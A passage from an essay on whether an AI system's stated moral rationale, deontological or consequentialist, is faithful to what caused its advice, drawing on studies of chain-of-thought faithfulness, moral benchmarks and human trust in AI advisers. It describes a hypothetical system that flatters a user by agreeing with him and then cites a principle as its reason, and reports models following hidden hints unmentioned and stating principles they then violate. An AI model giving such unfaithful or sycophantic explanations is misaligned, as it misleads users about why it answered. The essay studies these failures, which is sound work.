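| Compared ranked outcomes | "The outcome would be worse relative to you" | No | Yes |

The third row has "only partly" because Abe's promise affected the answer through the ranking, but the explanation leaves out the comparison of outcomes. If the consequentialist is right instead, every entry in the third column changes and the fourth column stays the same.

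The system's advice may also have a cause that neither rationale describes. Perhaps Abe mentioned that he would rather keep his promise, and the system has learned to agree with its users. "You gave your word" could then be a good reason for Abe to keep the promise but a false explanation of why the system told him to.

If Dreier is right that the two theories are notational variants, either rationale will do as a normative explanation. If Baumann is right that the verdicts don't determine which explanation is correct, a system that names one rationale needs evidence for it beyond its verdicts. But on either view, a system that was only agreeing with Abe misleads him if it presents one of these rationales as the cause of its answer.

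### Reasons given before and after a choice

In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) gave language models 640 dilemmas in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and the model must choose whom to save. They sometimes told a model to reason step by step before choosing, and sometimes to choose first and then explain. Another model sorted the reasons into 16 kinds, of which the researchers had labelled eight consequentialist and eight deontological.

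The paper reports that the consequentialist share exceeded the deontological share by an average of 0.052 before a choice and 0.230 after it. Since the two shares add up to 1, the consequentialist share averaged 0.526 before a choice and 0.615 after it, while the deontological share averaged 0.474 and then 0.385.

| | Reasoning before the choice | Explanation after the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist reasons | 52.6% | 61.5% |
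| Deontological reasons | 47.4% | 38.5% |
| Chose the larger group, when the groups differed in size | 79% | 64% |

Samway and colleagues describe the reasoning before a choice as tending to be deontological, but on average it was close to evenly split between deontological and consequentialist reasons. The shift towards consequentialist reasons after a choice is the clearer result.

The experiment doesn't hold the verdict fixed, because the order of the instructions also changed what the models chose. Models that chose first saved the larger group less often yet mentioned consequences more, so saving more people doesn't explain why they mentioned them more. The researchers suspect that these models chose by associations learned in training, such as one between social status and worth, and justified the choice afterwards. To test this properly, we would need to compare the reasons given before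 and after the same choice.

The labels are also a problem for studying equivalent theories because, as Samway and colleagues acknowledge, some reasons could belong to either consequentialism or deontology. "Save the vulnerable" is labeled deontological, but a consequentialist can rank outcomes higher when the vulnerable survive. "Save those with the longest to live" is labeled consequentialist, but a deontologist can think we have a duty to save the young. Models that appealed more often to the equal value of every life, which is labeled deontological, also tended to save the larger group more often.

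The models gave more deontological reasons when the groups were equal in size and more consequentialist ones when they weren't. Samway and colleagues take this to mean that models switch between moral frameworks. But someone with a single theory, on which we should save the most lives and treat people fairly when the numbers are equal, would give the same pattern of reasons.

### Does the stated reason drive the answer?

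AI researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached its answer. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) includes a set of instructions warning models against giving reasons that played no part in their answer and leaving out factors that did. A system that agreed with Abe to please him, but cited his promise as its reason, would do both.

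Researchers can test for this omission by adding a hint to a question, such as a suggestion that a certain answer is correct, and checking whether the model follows the hint without mentioning it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites experiments by Turpin and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues in which models frequently did this. It also cites evidence that written reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to get the answer, and that models sometimes keep reasoning long after they have settled on an answer.

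Researchers can also interfere with a model's reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes experiments on Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. If the model gives the same answer whatever they do to its reasoning, the reasoning probably didn't produce the answer.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) separates three conditions, which we can apply to Abe's question.

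- **Sufficiency:** the written reasoning determines the answer. "He promised, and promises must be kept" meets this condition.
- **Completeness:** the reasoning contains everything in the question that affected the answer. If Abe's stated preference made a difference, it has to appear.
- **Necessity:** changing the reasoning would change the answer. If we rewrote it so that Abe had never promised and the system still told him to keep his promise, this condition would fail.

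An invented justification can easily be enough to support a conclusion, so a reader can't tell whether the reasons came first just by checking whether the conclusion follows from them.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, test explanations by how well they help someone predict what the model will do next. They showed a second model a question and the first model's answer, and asked it to predict the first model's answer to a slightly different question. Then they let it read the first model's explanation and predict again. The score is

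(accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it).

The score is the net share of errors that an explanation removes. If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the score is 0.09/0.30 = 30%. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics. Every model's explanations helped, with scores from 11% to 36.5%. But the average score on moral dilemmas was 6%, the lowest of the seven sets of questions. The average on a set about diabetes was 42.8%.

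One of their examples shows how a respectable principle can fail as a causal explanation. GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car go straight on, killing four men, and swerving, killing four women. It chose to go straight on and explained that, since the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved, contrary to that principle.

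A model can give different answers to the same question by chance, so one pair of answers proves little. But Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same dilemma, and when Mayne and colleagues asked two other models the same questions many times, randomness accounted for less than half of the gap between the models' scores and a perfect score.

Part of this experiment does hold the verdict fixed while varying the reason. Mayne and colleagues replaced some explanations with ones written by a different model that had given the same answer. A model's own explanation raised the prediction score by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points more than the substitute did, depending on the model family. This suggests that models have a little information about themselves that an outsider can't get from their answers.

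The test can't distinguish exactly equivalent rationales, though. A perfect predictor who knew the whole of each theory would predict the same verdict in every case, whether the rationale was "He gave his word" or "the outcome would be worse relative to him". The researchers detected the mismatch in GPT-5.2's explanation only because its stated principle implied a different verdict from the one it gave. A good score can confirm that a system responds to promises, but not whether it treats the promise or the ranking of outcomes as what makes the act wrong.

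Researchers could look inside the model instead. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) studies 14 models whose components can be inspected, and examines whether they use the same components to judge a theft as they do to judge a rude remark or a risky shortcut. Even this is hard to establish, because a component that affects the answer might respond to moral content, to evaluation of any kind, or just to a cue word. Finding out whether a model treats a promise as a reason in itself or as a feature of an outcome would require a much finer distinction.

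### Grading the reasoning

Most tests of models' moral abilities have looked at verdicts, but *MoReBench* (2025) grades the reasoning. It contains 1,000 dilemmas with 23,018 criteria, written by 53 people with training or experience in moral philosophy. A criterion might require the reasoning to identify a certain consideration or explain how two considerations interact, and each criterion is weighted by importance.

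To check that the criteria didn't favour one conclusion, the researchers had experts write good arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 of the dilemmas. The two sets averaged 0.53 and 0.55, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. This check compared arguments of roughly equal quality for different verdicts. To study equivalent theories, researchers would need to compare different reasons for the same verdict.

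Another 150 of the benchmark's examples require models to reason within a named theory, such as Kant's or Bentham's. A model that can do this on request can justify the same act in several ways, so if it gives Abe a fluent Kantian justification, that is poor evidence that Kantian reasoning produced the verdict.

In a *Nature* paper, Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues (2026) distinguish moral performance (giving acceptable answers) from moral competence (giving them on the basis of morally relevant considerations). They warn of the "facsimile problem", which *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) explains as the problem that a model may imitate the form of moral reasoning without stable commitments behind it.

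UAB Reporter (2026) describes the tests proposed in the paper. It is a news site of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of the paper's authors teaches. Under the proposal, evaluators should change details of a case that matter morally and others that don't. For example, it matters whether a lie to your spouse is part of planning a surprise party, but not whether you tell it on a Monday or a Tuesday. Evaluators should also change the question's format, because some models have given opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple-choice or open-ended.

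In Abe's case, the system's verdict should change if the person he made the promise to has released him from it, and stay the same if only the day of the week is different. A system could pass this test with either the deontological theory or its consequentialist counterpart, since both treat the release as relevant and the weekday as irrelevant. Moral competence in this sense doesn't require a settled view about what ultimately makes acts right.

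### How people respond to the reason

*People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four studies of trust with 2,604 participants in total. In one study, an adviser, described to some participants as human and to others as an AI system, considered dilemmas such as whether to smother a crying baby so that soldiers won't find a group of people in hiding. A utilitarian adviser recommended the killing and appealed to the greater good, while a non-utilitarian adviser rejected it and said that killing people is just wrong.

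Myers and Everett found that participants trusted AI advisers less than human advisers who gave the same advice. Participants also trusted utilitarian advisers less than non-utilitarian ones when one person's death was a means of saving others. When the death was only a side effect, they trusted utilitarian advisers more, but this was because more of them agreed with the advice. Once Myers and Everett controlled for agreement, participants trusted non-utilitarian advisers more in both kinds of case.

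The adviser's reason and verdict changed together, so participants may have distrusted the willingness to kill a baby, not the appeal to the greater good. The result therefore doesn't show that an AI system should avoid consequentialist explanations. Adjusting for whether participants agreed with the adviser doesn't solve this, because the two advisers still recommended different things. An adviser who refused to smother the baby because that outcome ranks lower might sound strange, or might be trusted as much as one who called killing wrong.

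People seem to expect consequentialist verdicts from AI systems. In a later study, 377 participants compared four advisers by their patterns of verdicts, and 48.5% picked the one who always gave the utilitarian answer as the most likely to be AI. Participants put the most trust in the adviser who never gave that answer.

Two other experiments kept the recommendation the same and changed the support for it. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) asked people whether it is right to push a stranger off a footbridge to save five others. When ChatGPT advised pushing, 70% said pushing was right if the advice came with an argument, and 77% if it didn't. Neither this difference nor the effect of adding an argument to the opposite advice was statistically significant.

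*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) used more ordinary dilemmas. In one, you have agreed to sell your old laptop to your uncle for $200, and then find you could get $300 online. In the third study, 663 people answered a dilemma, read an AI system's recommendation to take the selfish option, and answered again. One group read good reasons for the recommendation, another read only a neutral description of the dilemma, and a third read absurd reasons, such as that fortune-telling squirrels predict the higher price will make you a legend.

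Good reasons were no more persuasive than no reasons. With no reasons, people's answers moved 6.94 points towards the selfish option, but with absurd reasons they moved 6.93 points the other way. Landes and colleagues conclude that people tend to defer to the recommendation unless something in it looks obviously wrong. They advise caution about the reversal because they hadn't predicted it.

Neither experiment compares a deontological reason with its consequentialist counterpart, so we don't know whether people would respond differently to the two, though there is some reason to think they would. In *making moral arguments*, Kreps advises speakers who want to play down a view's moral basis to say the view rests on harm and on helping people. She also warns that audiences treat a moral stance as a commitment and expect the speaker to stick to it.

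If that carries over to AI systems, a consequentialist explanation could mislead Abe even when it is accurate, because two explanations that are equivalent in theory can lead an ordinary listener to expect different things. If the system tells him that he must keep his promise because of the outcome, he may expect it to change its answer when ten promises are at stake instead of two. But the consequentialist version of an absolute constraint forbids him to break his promise however many others are at stake.

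### What should the system say?

A system whose verdict fits several principles could answer Abe in one of three ways.

| Policy | Example |
|---|---|
| Give one rationale | "Don't break it. You gave your word." |
| Give several | "Don't break it. Some philosophers would say this is because you gave your word, and others because the outcome would be worse relative to you." |
| Leave the reason open | "Don't break it. People disagree about what ultimately makes it wrong." |

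An explanation that gives only one rationale is the easiest to understand. "You gave your word" also gives Abe a fairly good idea of what the system would say about other promises, even if the consequentialist theory is true. Whether the explanation is honest depends on what the system is claiming. If Dreier is right, the system claims nothing that a consequentialist would deny. If Baumann is right, the system is taking a side, so it should present the rationale as an opinion and have some evidence for it besides the verdicts. It also shouldn't imply that the rationale caused its answer unless there is evidence of that too.

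A single rationale also gives Abe something definite to argue against. But if he shows that it is mistaken, and the system keeps its verdict and switches to the other rationale, he could fairly suspect that the first one never mattered. A system that gives one rationale should therefore be willing to reconsider its verdict when that rationale fails, or admit that it has other grounds.

Giving Abe both rationales helps him understand the disagreement, and he may find one convincing even if he rejects the other. The system has to present them as alternatives, however, because on Baumann's view they can't both be what ultimately makes the act wrong. Presenting them as two arguments for the same conclusion would exaggerate the support for it. If Abe thought that each independently had a 70% chance of being sound, he would put the chance that at least one is sound at 1 − 0.3² = 91%. But if a consequentializer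 derived her ranking from the deontologist's verdicts, any mistake in those verdicts is also in the ranking, so her agreement adds no further support.

A long list can also make the verdict harder to contest, because Abe may think he has to refute everything on it. The system can help by telling him which objections would change its answer.

**Leaving the reason open** is the most honest policy about what makes the act wrong, if the verdicts really don't settle it. But it isn't honest about what caused the recommendation if the developers know, for example, that they trained the system always to recommend keeping promises. It is also not much use on its own, because Abe learns nothing he could apply to another case and can object only to the verdict. The experiments on advice suggest that many people would follow the recommendation anyway, whereas absurd reasons at least alerted them that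 something was wrong.

The system can avoid most of these problems if it leaves the ultimate reason open but tells Abe which facts its verdict depends on. It could say that he made a promise, that the other person hasn't released him from it, and that Bert and Carl are responsible for their own promises. The deontologist and her consequentialist counterpart agree that these facts matter, so the system doesn't have to choose between them. If the other person released him yesterday, Abe can say so. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) treats recognizing gaps in the available information as part of moral competence. Before giving its verdict, a system that can do this would ask Abe whether the other person had released him.

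He can also check the explanation by asking the same question with one fact changed, much as Mayne and colleagues did. If the system still tells him to keep a promise he has been released from, its explanation was wrong about what the verdict depended on.

This seems the best policy for most conversations, but Abe may want to dispute a principle rather than a fact. Suppose he argues that he has no more reason than a bystander to prefer the outcome in which he keeps his promise. That argument undermines the verdict only if the verdict rests on the consequentialist theory. The system then has to tell him whether his argument, if sound, would change its answer, and it can't do that without relying on one theory more than the other.
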